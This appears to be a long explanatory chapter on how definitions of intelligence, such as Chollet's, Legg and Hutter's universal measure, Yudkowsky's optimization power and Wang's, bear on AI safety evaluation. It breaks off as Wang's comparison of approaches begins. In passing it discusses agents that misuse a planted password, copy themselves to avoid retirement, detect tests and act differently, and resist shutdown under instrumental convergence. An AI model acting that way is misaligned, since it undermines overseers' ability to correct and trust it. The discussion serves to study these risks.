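# Defining Intelligence for AI Safety: Adaptability versus Task Performance

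## What a definition of intelligence has to do for AI safety

AI safety is the study of how AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Much of the work is measurement. Before a company releases a model, its staff or an outside institute tests it, and the results help determine which safeguards the model gets. Testers have to choose what to measure, and their choice usually depends on a definition of intelligence, often an unstated one. These definitions fall into two broad groups. Process-based definitions equate intelligence with how a system learns and adapts, while task-performance definitions equate it with how well a system does on a set of tasks, however it came to do so.

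Imagine two AI systems, Archive and Scout, that can each break into a company's computer network. On the same test network, both succeed in eight out of ten attempts and take about an hour. Archive's developers trained it on thousands of records of past break-ins, and it looks for one that fits the network it is attacking. Scout's developers gave it almost none of these records. It probes the network, works out how the parts connect and finds a way in the first time it encounters the network.

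For anyone who runs a network like the test one, a safety assessor should treat Archive and Scout alike, since a break-in does the same damage either way. *Intelligence*, a chapter in the textbook of the French AI safety centre CeSIA, takes this view and concludes that safety work should look at capabilities and leave intelligence aside. But the test covered only one network. On software released last week, Archive's success rate would probably fall because its records wouldn't cover it, while Scout's might hardly change. Removing break-in records from the training data might prevent Archive from breaking in but would do little to Scout.

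Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, gives a general rule that fits the case. Task performance is the right measure if and only if handling the task as specified is all that anyone wants from the system. It falls short where a system has to cope with situations its creator did not plan for. Chollet was writing for people who build AI, but the rule carries over: equal scores mean equal danger only over the ground that the test covered. (Real systems are mixtures of Archive and Scout, which makes the assessor's job harder.)

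Both families of definitions go back to the early decades of the field, according to Chollet. Marvin Minsky's 1968 definition of AI was about machines performing "tasks that would require intelligence if done by humans". John McCarthy's, in a later paraphrase, was about machines that can do tasks they have never seen and that nobody prepared them for. In people, skill at tasks and the ability to learn new ones usually go together. No one is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it, and the skill is decent evidence of a general ability to learn. A chess program's skill is not evidence of this ability, because its developers can produce the skill with built-in knowledge or more training data.

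### Skill, capability, adaptability, propensity

Skill, capability, adaptability and propensity need separate names because testers often infer one from another. Skill is how well a system performs a given task at a given time, such as Archive's eight break-ins out of ten. Capability is what a system can do when someone sets it up and prompts it to do its best. This depends partly on the harness, the software around a model that feeds it observations, stores its notes and carries out its actions. If Archive manages two break-ins in ten with a clumsy harness and eight with a good one, the lower figure mostly reflects the harness, and Archive's capability is at least the higher one. Adaptability is the ability to handle situations or learn tasks for which nobody prepared the system, as when Scout breaks into last week's software. Propensity is what a system tends to do when it has a choice.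 A tester could examine it by giving Scout a routine maintenance job, leaving an administrator's password in a file Scout doesn't need, and checking whether Scout uses the password.

*Just aware enough* (2026) cites a definition by Harding and Sharadin under which a model has a capability if, under appropriate conditions, it would reliably succeed when it "tries". A model that fails a test may therefore be unable to do the task, or the test may not have got it to try properly. Elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out a model's best performance, makes the second explanation less likely but can't rule it out.

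A model can also have a dangerous capability without the propensity to use it. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) gives the example of a model that could instruct somebody in developing a bioweapon but doesn't. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young expect propensities to matter more as models become capable of more dangerous acts.

Some older definitions of intelligence play little part in risk assessment. The Turing test, which is based on imitation of humans, measures how human a system seems in conversation. According to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, GPT-4.5 barely made the news when it passed the test in 2025. Consciousness has no agreed test, and CeSIA points out that a system can do harm without being conscious or resembling a brain.

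### Choosing a definition for a purpose

Wang (2019), in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes a dictionary definition, which describes how people already use a word, from a working definition, which prescribes how to use it for a particular purpose. Wang judges working definitions by four requirements that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap drew up while trying to define probability: similarity to common usage, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity.

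Carnap thought solutions to problems of this sort should be judged by whether they are satisfactory, and more so than their rivals. He thought it made no good sense to ask whether they were right or wrong. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) retells his example of the word "fish", which once included whales and seals. Zoologists replaced it with a narrower concept that was somewhat further from ordinary usage but allowed them to state more general laws.

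Wang is firm that some definitions are better than others, but their ranking depends on who is choosing. Wang wanted a definition that would guide people building AI, so a fruitful definition was one that helped research. For a safety assessor, a fruitful definition is one that could change a decision, such as whether to release a model or which safeguards to require. A definition that is useful for research may not help with those decisions.

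### How divided the field is

*A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gathers 70-odd definitions: 18 from dictionaries, encyclopedias and professional groups, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. Minsky's definition, "the ability to solve hard problems", is about tasks, while the psychologist Herbert Woodrow's, "the capacity to acquire capacity", is about process. Edwin Boring defines intelligence as whatever intelligence tests measure. Legg and Hutter grant that no definition is objectively the correct one, but they find that most describe intelligence as a property of an agent acting in an environment, related to success at some goal and dependent on how well the agent adapts to different goals and environments. In their own definition, learning and adapting are implicit in the ability to achieve goals, so the border between task-based and process-based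 definitions is blurry.

More recently, *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025) reported a survey of researchers in language processing, machine learning, neuroscience, linguistics and other fields. It received 303 complete responses between November 2024 and January 2025. The survey listed ten criteria, each with a short working definition. Respondents ticked those relevant to their own use of "intelligence", then those they thought current language models lacked.

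| Criterion | Relevant to intelligence | Lacking in language models |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization | 86% | 54% |
| Adaptability | 83% | 55% |
| Reasoning | 83% | 59% |
| Knowledge acquisition | 79% | 44% |
| Problem solving | 74% | 32% |
| Planning | 70% | 58% |
| Perception | 63% | 47% |
| Goal achievement | 55% | 32% |
| Interaction with an environment | 45% | 43% |
| Embodiment | 23% | 53% |

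Clearly more respondents chose adaptability, defined in the survey as making sense of new environments or handling novel tasks, than goal achievement. But they could choose any number of options, so this result doesn't show that they preferred process-based definitions. The percentages imply that at least 57% chose both adaptability and "problem solving", which here meant solving specific problems in a familiar domain and is close to plain skill. Most researchers therefore seem to want the word "intelligence" to cover both.

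Respondents were more pessimistic about testing. About 62% said that no existing test measures intelligence adequately, and the most popular option, tests of generalization, got 37%. The sample leans towards academics in Europe and North America who cared enough about the topic to answer. Many people dropped out of the survey after filling in their personal details, and Højer and colleagues suspect that even interested researchers find it hard to specify what they mean by intelligence. The right-hand column describes models that are now about two years old, so it is probably more out of date than the left-hand column.

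Industry leaders still use the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) loosely. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker NVIDIA, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither named a definition or a test.

If Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025) are right, better wording would settle only part of this. In *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, they argue that researchers lean towards one of two conceptions of intelligence, mostly without saying so. Realists hold that intelligence is a single capacity that can be measured in any system. Pluralists hold that there are many capacities, each specific to its context, with no common scale.

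Models improve regularly as developers add parameters and training data, a pattern known as scaling laws. Realists see one recipe improving results in many fields at once and conclude that models are converging on general intelligence. Pluralists conclude that developers have become good at optimizing for their own benchmarks. Oldenburg and colleagues quote the engineer Stuart Dreyfus, who compared claims of progress towards general intelligence to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon. When performance jumps suddenly, realists see a new ability emerging, while pluralists suspect that pass-or-fail scoring makes smooth improvement look abrupt. Given these views, realists worry most about a single system that outdoes people at everything, while pluralists worry most about separate harms in different areas, such as biased decisions in criminal justice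 or lost jobs.

This plausibly explains why the arguments keep recurring, but Oldenburg and colleagues base it on a reading of published papers. They did not ask researchers which conception they held and then check how they interpreted a scaling curve. Their division between realists and pluralists also doesn't match the one between the two families of definition, since they class both Legg and Hutter's measure and Chollet's as realist. Someone can therefore choose a process-based definition without being a pluralist, or the reverse.

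Pluralism also has a problem, as the paper acknowledges. If every successful adaptation counts as intelligent, the word no longer distinguishes among them, and other properties, such as danger to other agents, become more useful. An assessor can use those properties without siding with either camp.

### Five questions for any definition

1. Can testers measure it on a real system? Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, argue that definitions based on learning win here, because speed of adaptation is an obvious metric, whereas definitions based on doing need an ever-growing pile of benchmarks. That is too quick. To measure speed of adaptation, testers need tasks that are new to the system, and they often don't know what was in its training data. And an assessor worried about five dangerous tasks needs five good tests,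 which is a long way short of a benchmark for everything.

2. Does it separate more dangerous systems from less dangerous ones? The assessor is after a risk-relevant property: a measurable feature that changes how likely or how severe harm would be. A chess rating ranks systems very finely and is no use for this. Low scores also need care. The *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* warns that the worst behaviour testers find is typically only a lower bound on the worst a model could do.

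3. Does it predict behaviour in new situations? This is where Archive and Scout part ways. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*, describes an "evaluation gap": benchmark results alone cannot reliably predict real-world usefulness or risk. Process-based definitions promise to do better. Whether they deliver is an empirical matter.

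4. Can a developer raise the score without raising the property? Chollet notes that winning entries in machine-learning competitions are often so specialized that nobody can use them on the real version of the problem. With dangerous abilities the incentive may run the other way. A developer who wants to release a model has reason to like a low score, and half-hearted elicitation will produce one while the danger stays where it was.

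5. Does it tell an assessor anything about propensity?

The last of these has a mathematical side, which Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, bring out. Standard models of testing give the chance that a system with ability θ succeeds on a task of difficulty b as σ(a(θ − b)), where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1 and a sets how steep it is. More ability never hurts. Propensities often behave differently. Offer a system 10 dollars for certain, 30 dollars at even odds, or 500 dollars with a 1% chance. The middle offer is worth the most on average (15 dollars, against 10 and 5), and a system can miss it by being too reckless or too cautious. So Romero-Alvarado and colleagues multiply two curves:

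P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − b_l)) · σ(a(b_u − θ))

Here θ is the strength of the tendency, b_l and b_u are the lower and upper limits of the range that suits the task, and A rescales the result so that it peaks at 1. The graph rises to a peak and then falls. If b_u goes to infinity, the second curve drops out, leaving the ordinary capability model.

Across six families of language models, propensity and capability together predicted behaviour better than either did alone. This is a good reason to doubt that one intelligence score, on which higher is always better, can measure both.

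The experiment tested mild propensities, such as a preference for red over blue, and the purpose-built test sets were multiple choice. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young doubt that answers to short written scenarios reveal much about agents, which are models connected to tools through software that lets them act. In a questionnaire, a researcher might tell a model that its developers will retire it tomorrow and ask whether it would copy itself. An agent at work would have to notice the same news in an email among unrelated messages, and would have far more than two options. It might also behave differently because it had detected a test, which some models can now do, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026).

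## Intelligence as achieving goals: Legg and Hutter's measure and the argument from superintelligence

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) condense the 70-odd definitions they had collected into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then turn the sentence into a formula that applies, at least in principle, to any machine, animal or person. It is the most exact of the goal-based definitions. A less formal version of the same idea supports the standard argument that a superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity.

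### From a sentence to a formula

The set-up comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from rewards. At each turn, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. The agent tries to collect as much reward as it can. Whoever designs the environment sets the goal, such as winning at chess or escaping a maze, by deciding what earns a reward. People train animals in much the same way, as when a dog that only wants treats learns to roll over to get them.

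One of Legg and Hutter's examples is a game with two coins. In each round the player guesses how many heads will come up, and a right guess earns a dollar. With fair coins the best policy is to guess one head every time, which is right in half the rounds. If each coin instead lands heads nine times in ten, guessing one head is right in only 18% of rounds, and guessing two heads is right in 81%. A player who doesn't know which coins are in use has to watch the tosses and adjust the guesses.

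The formula adds up an agent's success over every environment of this kind:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in E

- π is the agent, meaning any rule that picks the next action from what has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, a rule for producing observations and rewards.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
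- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen computer, the "reference machine".
- Υ (upsilon) is the result, the agent's "universal intelligence".

The term 2^(−K) is a weight that halves with each extra bit of program, so an environment that needs 10 bits counts for 1/1,024. Some such weighting is unavoidable, because infinitely many environments can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation of the evidence. They point out that ordinary IQ tests rely on it too. Almost everyone asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10. A fourth-degree polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58, but no examiner would accept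 that answer. An agent that expects simple patterns should do well on average, and the weights ensure that it scores well.

### A performance measure that usually takes learning

The formula does not refer to how the agent works. Legg and Hutter say they would not care if an agent succeeded by using an enormous look-up table of prepared answers. Their definition is therefore based on task performance, measured across a very large number of tasks.

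Learning matters because the agent starts each environment without knowing which one it is in. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion, would get a very low Υ because it excels only at chess, which is complex enough to get little weight, and is useless in every other environment. Legg and Hutter compare it with a crude learner that keeps a table of which actions led to reward after which observations. This learner takes the action that looks best 90% of the time and a random one otherwise. It would lose every game of chess to Deep Blue but still get a higher Υ, because it can exploit simple regularities in almost any environment. A longer memory raises its score, as does the ability to plan one step ahead.

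AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had devised earlier and that no computer can run, has the highest score on the scale. It considers every computable environment consistent with its experience, weights them by simplicity, and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

Learning is the only practical way for an agent to do well across many environments, though in principle it could get a high score without learning. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, point out that it could memorize what AIXI would do for the first k steps, as long as later rewards count for little. But if the environment can send ten different signals at each step, a table of these actions for twenty steps would need about 10^20 entries.

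Legg and Hutter leave computing resources out of their measure, Υ. They argue that nobody would call a rat with human-level abilities more intelligent than a person just because its brain was smaller. Pei Wang, by contrast, makes scarce knowledge and resources part of the definition of intelligence. Needing more data does lower an agent's Υ, because the agent misses rewards while it is still learning the rules.

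### Two agents with the same score

A toy case with three environments shows how the weights work.

| Environment | K | Weight | Agent A's reward | Agent B's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Second | 3 | 1/8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Third | 5 | 1/32 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Agent A scores 0.9/4 + 0.2/8 + 0.1/32, which is 0.253. Agent B scores 0.5/4 + 0.8/8 + 0.9/32, which is also 0.253. B's plain average is much higher, at 0.73 against A's 0.40, but A gets the same score because it does better in the simplest environment.

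An environment's simplicity depends on the reference machine, much as a program's length depends on the language. Drawing a circle takes one line in a graphics language and perhaps a page in another. Suppose a different machine has a short command for what happens in the third environment but needs a long program for the first, so that their complexities swap. A now scores 0.078 and B scores 0.341. The agents were tied before and have not changed, but B's score is now more than four times A's.

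### How much the choice of machine matters

Legg and Hutter knew about this problem, and their defence starts from a standard theorem. Any universal machine can imitate any other using a translation program, so switching machines changes K by at most the length of that program. A hundred bits make little difference to the complexity of a long text, but the formula puts K in an exponent. A change of 3 bits, as in the toy case, can therefore multiply a weight by 8, and a change of 100 bits can multiply it by about 10^30. Legg and Hutter accepted that rankings could change, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the reference machines were simple.

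Eight years later, Leike and Hutter showed how badly the choice of reference machine can distort the measure. They take any policy that a computer can carry out, such as "do nothing", and imagine an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives zero reward forever after the first departure from it. On some reference machines this environment has a very short program and therefore gets nearly all of the weight, so "do nothing" scores almost as high as any agent can. AIXI also depends on a reference machine. If its designers use a rigged machine and its examiners use an ordinary one, AIXI can score close to the minimum. In another construction, 99.9% of the weight falls on an environment where the first action leads either to maximum reward forever or to none, so every agent scores above 0.999 or below 0.001.

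These machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter call them unnatural, but nobody has formally defined a natural one. One attempt looked for machines that are easy for other machines to imitate, but the ranking this required doesn't exist. Another idea is to require that programs for translating between machines be short. But a rigged machine can imitate an ordinary one with only about 10 extra bits when the rigging is accurate to one part in a thousand. Program length also has to be measured on some machine, which brings back the original problem of choosing one.

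So Υ is not an objective ranking. Real systems might still rank similarly under different sensible choices of machine, because the proofs concern only the worst case. A tester could try several machines and check whether the ranking changes.

The weights are a bigger worry for a safety assessor. As *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out, almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet Υ depends almost entirely on performance in those at or below 100 bits. A hundred bits is about a dozen characters of text, too little to describe a company's computer network. Suppose Archive, the system trained on records of past break-ins, went from never getting into such a network to always getting in. That change would raise its Υ by less than 2^(−100), or about 8 × 10^(−31), so an assessor reading the score would miss a change that matters for safety.

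One could keep the sum and change the weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. An assessor might instead weight environments by how much harm an agent could do in them. This would be worth measuring, but it would test dangerous capabilities rather than intelligence, and somebody would have to defend the weights case by case. Chollet rejects the idea of a universal scale altogether.

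### Bennett's charge of dualism

In *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, Bennett (2023) attributes the dependence on a reference machine to a deeper mistake, which he calls "computational dualism". Descartes thought of the mind as a separate substance that acts on the body through the pineal gland. Bennett argues that AI researchers think of intelligent software in the same way, with a computer in place of the gland.

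In Bennett's notation, f1 is the software, f2 is whatever interprets it (the hardware, or a reference machine) and f3 is the world in which it succeeds or fails. Success depends on f3(f2(f1)). Calling f1 intelligent on its own has no fixed meaning, because a different f2 would make the same software behave differently.

Bennett's alternative describes body, environment and goal together, and equates intelligence with how efficiently the whole system adapts. It also replaces simplicity with "weakness": among the policies that fit the examples seen so far, the system should choose the one that rules out the least. If a door opened at nine and at ten, "it opens in the morning" is a weaker rule than "it opens at nine and at ten only", and is more likely to hold tomorrow. *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (Bennett, 2025) describes experiments with binary arithmetic in which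 choosing by weakness improved the rate of generalization by 110% to 500% over choosing by simplicity.

Bennett's theory is still somewhat arbitrary. His proof that weakness is the best guide assumes a fixed vocabulary of things the system can sense and do, and it assumes that all tasks are equally likely. He can fairly reply that the vocabulary is a physical fact about the system, whereas the tester chooses the reference machine. The assumption about tasks is harder to accept, because real tasks are far from equally likely.

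Bennett also concludes that artificial general intelligence will be safer and more limited than theorists have supposed. His upper bound is little reassurance by itself, since a system could stay within it and still be far more capable than people. The practical part of his criticism, that any reported score measures a model and its harness together, is easier to accept.

### Turning the ideal into a test

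Another drawback of K is that no program can calculate it for every environment. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition and a test are different things, and compare intelligence with randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no regularities. Nobody can check a sequence for every regularity, so statisticians check for a large number of them. If randomness were defined as passing those checks, anyone could construct an orderly sequence that passed.

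For a practical test, Legg and Hutter suggest generating programs at random, running the agent in the environments they describe, and weighting each result by program length. A tester could also run the programs in order of length, starting with the shortest, and wipe the agent's memory each time so that it can't learn the order. They propose replacing K with Levin's Kt complexity, which accounts for running time as well as length and which a computer can calculate.

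Hernández-Orallo's C-Test, which is older than the formula, already uses Kt. Its letter puzzles have a calculated difficulty. In one with a complexity of 12, the test-taker has to find the next letter in a, a, z, c, y, e, x. The answer is g, because the puzzle interleaves one series that steps backwards (a, z, y, x) with another that skips forwards (a, c, e, g). The test gave plausible results when people took it. Legg and Hutter object that the person or machine being tested only observes, while the real world requires action.

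In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg and Joel Veness produced a practical version of the measure for agents that act. They chose the weights symmetrically, so that an agent acting at random scores in the middle of the scale. Any such test must use a particular programming language for its environments. The choice is still arbitrary, but it is explicit, so other testers can change it and rerun the test.

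### Optimization power

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn about superintelligent AI, measures success at goals differently in *Measuring Optimization Power*, an essay from 2008. List the outcomes that could have happened, rank them by the system's preferences, and count how many are at least as good as the one it achieved. Then

optimization power = log₂(all outcomes ÷ outcomes at least as good)

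If only 1 in 1,024 possible outcomes is at least as good as the one a system achieved, the result scores 10 bits. If 32 of the 1,024 are at least as good, it scores 5. Each additional bit means that half as many outcomes are at least as good. This number is much easier to picture than Υ because it describes one result on one occasion, whereas Υ is an average over infinitely many environments.

Brute force can produce optimization power. Choosing the best of 1,024 random options typically yields about 10 bits. A system that finds an equally good option in eight tries gets the same score, although it searched more cleverly. Yudkowsky therefore suggested measuring intelligence as optimization power divided by the resources used. If the resource is the number of tries, random search scores about 0.01 bits per try and the cleverer system scores 1.25.

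The division brings the measure close to a process-based view, because efficiency now counts as well as the result. How close depends on what the denominator includes. If it includes only what a system uses during the attempt, Archive will score very high, since it may find the right record at once. Scout, which works out each new network for itself, scores higher than Archive only if the assessor also counts the thousands of records in Archive's training.

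People who discussed the idea online disagreed about what to count. One participant in the LessWrong discussion *How to measure optimisation power* held that the original measure already includes processor time and memory, since a system that wastes them has worse outcomes. Richard Kennaway, commenting on MinibearRex's 2012 repost of *Measuring Optimization Power*, wondered whether the right unit might be bits per second, but noted that the score would then rise with clock speed, and a desk calculator doesn't become intelligent by running a billion times faster. A comment on the original essay objected that checkers is solved and a program can now play it perfectly by a mechanical process, so a high score need not reflect anything that feels like an achievement.

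This measure also depends on a choice of baseline, much as Legg and Hutter's depends on the choice of reference machine. Each possible outcome needs a probability, and *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a later review of such proposals, bases these probabilities on what would happen by default if the system did nothing or took some standard action. Suppose a result has a 1-in-1,024 chance when all outcomes are equally likely, but would have had a one-in-four chance without the system. It then counts as 10 bits of optimisation against the first baseline but only 2 against the second.

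The second baseline suits safety work better, because an assessor wants to know what difference a system makes. But the calculation also needs the system's preferences, which are often what the assessor is trying to find out. The assessor can avoid this problem by picking an outcome that people fear, such as a stolen database, and asking how much more likely the system could make it. The result measures capability for one kind of harm.

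### Intelligence without good intentions

The best-known account of how intelligence relates to goals is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2012 orthogonality thesis. It holds that more or less any level of intelligence could, in principle, go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. For example, a superintelligent AI might have making paperclips as its only final goal. The name comes from geometry, because the thesis treats intelligence and goals as perpendicular axes of a graph on which an agent could be at almost any point.

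Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at means-end reasoning, or finding good ways to reach whatever goal one has. This is close to Legg and Hutter's idea, and Bennett observes that their measure assumes orthogonality. In their formula, the environment supplies the reward and the agent doesn't control how it is assigned. Legg and Hutter's reason is that an agent in control of its own rewards could give itself the maximum forever, rather like a person taking drugs. Because the examiner supplies every goal, Υ by design doesn't measure propensity, meaning what a system would do with goals of its own.

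A second thesis, instrumental convergence, is that an agent will probably find it useful to survive, improve itself and acquire resources, whatever it ultimately wants. A paperclip maximizer would then be dangerous because it would have reasons to resist being switched off and to treat people as raw material.

Some critics reject orthogonality outright. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that perception, learning and reasoning evolved to serve survival, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs. On this view, intelligence always comes with values, and the paperclip story is highly unrealistic. Animal intelligence may well always come with values, but Bostrom's thesis is about what is possible, and engineers don't have to give a machine the needs of an organism. Even an animal's values need not be ones that people would like.

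Other critics accept the orthogonality thesis but question how much it proves. According to *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Bostrom's arguments establish that a clever machine could in theory have terrible goals, but people use the thesis as if it made hostile AI likely. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) similarly objects that the argument for catastrophe needs a strong version of the instrumental convergence thesis, which the leading defences don't establish. Both points seem fair. A definition of intelligence can't settle how likely bad goals are, because that depends on how developers train their systems.

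### One word, two meanings?

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, raise an objection about the word "intelligence" itself. They set out the standard argument like this:

1. People may well build a superintelligent AI one day, and they would be unable to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

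Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In the first premise, a superintelligence is far better than people in virtually every domain of interest, so the word means general intelligence. In the second, it means instrumental intelligence, or skill at reaching given goals. An argument that relies on two meanings of the same word is invalid, so they try using a single meaning throughout.

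If "intelligence" means general intelligence in both premises, the second premise looks doubtful. People can reflect on their goals and sometimes change them. Someone brought up to count grains of sand might one day decide that it was a waste of a life. A machine better than people at virtually everything should also be able to reflect on its goals and change them.

If "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence in both premises, the first premise is doubtful. AlphaGo plays Go better than any human and threatens nobody, because it evaluates nothing beyond the board. In the scenarios people fear, a game-playing machine works out that more computing power would help it, or that dead people can't switch it off. Müller and Cannon call this moving to a wider frame, and they regard the ability to do it as a mark of general intelligence. They ask why an improved AlphaGo that can arrive at "I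 cannot win at Go if I am turned off" couldn't also arrive at "Some things are more important than me winning at Go". Any line between the two thoughts seems arbitrary to them.

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) argues that a superintelligent Go player could consider the idea that killing everyone is bad, other things being equal, without having to accept it. Greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to believe false claims, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", then the claim that killing everyone is bad, with the number of wins held equal, is also false.

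Häggström thinks an AI that reflected on its goals would usually keep them. A paperclip maximizer that considered protecting ecosystems instead would compare the two goals by the number of paperclips, because it has no other standard. Switching would mean fewer paperclips, so it would keep its goal. The exceptions are odd cases, such as a stronger AI threatening to destroy every paperclip unless the maximizer changes its goal, and offering 10^17 paperclips if it does. The maximizer would then change its goal because doing so would result in more paperclips.

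Häggström admits that this reasoning is somewhat circular, because it assumes that an agent can have a fixed final goal. The assumption would fail if objective moral facts existed, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and knowing them compelled the agent to act on them. Philosophers dispute all three claims. Häggström is sceptical that all three are true but gives the combination some probability, which lowers the estimated risk without removing it. Even if they are all true, humans might not be safe. If the correct morality required maximizing pleasure, a superintelligence might replace human brains with something that produces pleasure more efficiently.

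Müller and Cannon's strongest claim is that no single notion of intelligence is broad enough to be dangerous and also narrow enough to exclude ethical reflection on goals. AIXI looks like a counterexample. It finds the best means in every computable environment, including those with people who hold moral opinions, and it would model those opinions whenever they affected its rewards. Yet it cannot revise what it is rewarded for, as Müller and Cannon themselves note. So a single notion of intelligence can coherently meet both conditions. The counterexample is limited, though, because AIXI is a mathematical construct that no computer can run, and the systems people actually build might not separate their goals from their reasoning so neatly.

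Müller and Cannon concede that highly capable instrumental AI could do significant, perhaps even catastrophic, damage if people designed or used it badly. This concession matters more than the disagreement to somebody deciding whether to release a model, because they need to know what the system can do and tends to do, whether or not it is generally intelligent.

### Two routes to breadth

How a system acquired its wide range of abilities also matters to the dispute. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, starts from Legg's definition and distinguishes two approaches to developing AI. In the task-based approach, developers optimize a system for each task separately. Ngo compares this to electricity, a powerful and general technology for which engineers still had to design each application. In the generalization-based approach, the system can take on new tasks with little or no task-specific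 training because it draws on what it learned elsewhere.

A task-based system with a thousand separate skills, each as narrow as AlphaGo's, has no obvious way to step outside the frames its developers gave it, so Müller and Cannon have some reason to doubt the first premise. A system that generalizes would routinely move between frames. It could learn from bargaining that people sometimes obstruct plans, and apply this in another setting, without ever questioning its final goal.

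Developers have a commercial reason to want systems that generalize. They can collect millions of chess games, but nobody has millions of examples of running a particular kind of company, so a system that runs one will have to rely on experience from elsewhere.

The two approaches could produce the same rewards in the same environments, and so the same Υ, but they give developers different amounts of control. As with Archive and Scout, leaving break-ins out of the training could be enough to keep a task-based system from learning them, while a system that generalizes might still learn them from ordinary programming and network maintenance.

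## Intelligence as adaptation with limited knowledge and resources: Pei Wang's definition

Legg and Hutter leave computing resources out of their measure. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University in Philadelphia, thinks scarcity makes intelligence necessary. He considers an information-processing system intelligent if it can "adapt to its environment while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". AIXI has the top score on Legg and Hutter's scale, but it isn't intelligent by Wang's definition because it never runs short of computing power.

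In a survey that Dagmar Monett and Colin Lewis reported in 2018, 58.6% of the 567 respondents agreed with Wang's definition. That doesn't mean they preferred it to Legg and Hutter's, since someone can agree with both.

### What the definition requires

Wang starts by contrasting intelligence with ordinary software. A programmer specifies which output should go with each input, finds an algorithm that produces those outputs, and runs it. This approach fails if nobody can specify the right outputs, if nobody knows an algorithm, or if the algorithm takes too long. Chess is an example of the last problem, because a program could in principle check every possible line of play, but no computer would ever finish. People often face such problems and usually cope with them.

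"Insufficient" therefore has a precise meaning. A system's knowledge is insufficient when it has no procedure that is sure to solve the problem, and its resources are insufficient when it can't afford to run such a procedure. The definition comes down to four conditions:

- **Finite processing capacity.** The system's speed and memory stay roughly constant, so it has to decide what to spend them on.
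- **Real-time operation.** New tasks can arrive at any moment, including while the system is busy, and all of them are more or less urgent. A correct answer may be worthless if it comes too late.
- **Openness to unexpected tasks.** The system must deal with anything that reaches it in a form it can read, even if the task is beyond its present skills or the information contradicts its beliefs.
- **Learning from experience.** The system uses its past to predict what will happen and keeps revising its beliefs. This happens within the lifetime of one system, which rules out the evolution of a species.

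Wang calls the first three the Assumption of Insufficient Knowledge and Resources, or AIKR. It requires more than limited resources, since a pocket calculator has very limited resources but enough for arithmetic. The economist Herbert Simon had already described people as reasoning within limits, which he called bounded rationality. Wang points out that a system could trivially fit Simon's description by accepting only the tasks it can already do, which the openness condition rules out.

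### Why an intelligent system can fail

For Wang, adaptation is the attempt to adjust, whether or not it succeeds. Suppose Scout has broken into fifty test networks, and in most of them the easiest way in was through a forgotten old server. Scout now looks for old servers first. The next company has set one up as a trap, and Scout triggers the alarm. Scout failed because of what it had learned, but the change in its behaviour still counts as adaptive because it made sense given its experience so far.

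On this view, the opposite of intelligence is an ability that never changes. Wang calls this instinct in animals and computation in machines, and Archive would be an example if it never updated its records. An unchanging system is often the better choice, because it is simpler and more efficient in a stable environment, and learning doesn't help in a completely chaotic one. Intelligence is useful when the environment changes, but slowly enough for the past to be some guide.

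A single test result, good or bad, is therefore weak evidence about a system's intelligence in Wang's sense. This is awkward for safety assessors, who mostly care about results.

### Wang's case against the rivals

Wang applies Carnap's four requirements (similarity to common usage, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity) to five approaches to AI. Each approach aims to reproduce a different feature of the human mind in a computer.

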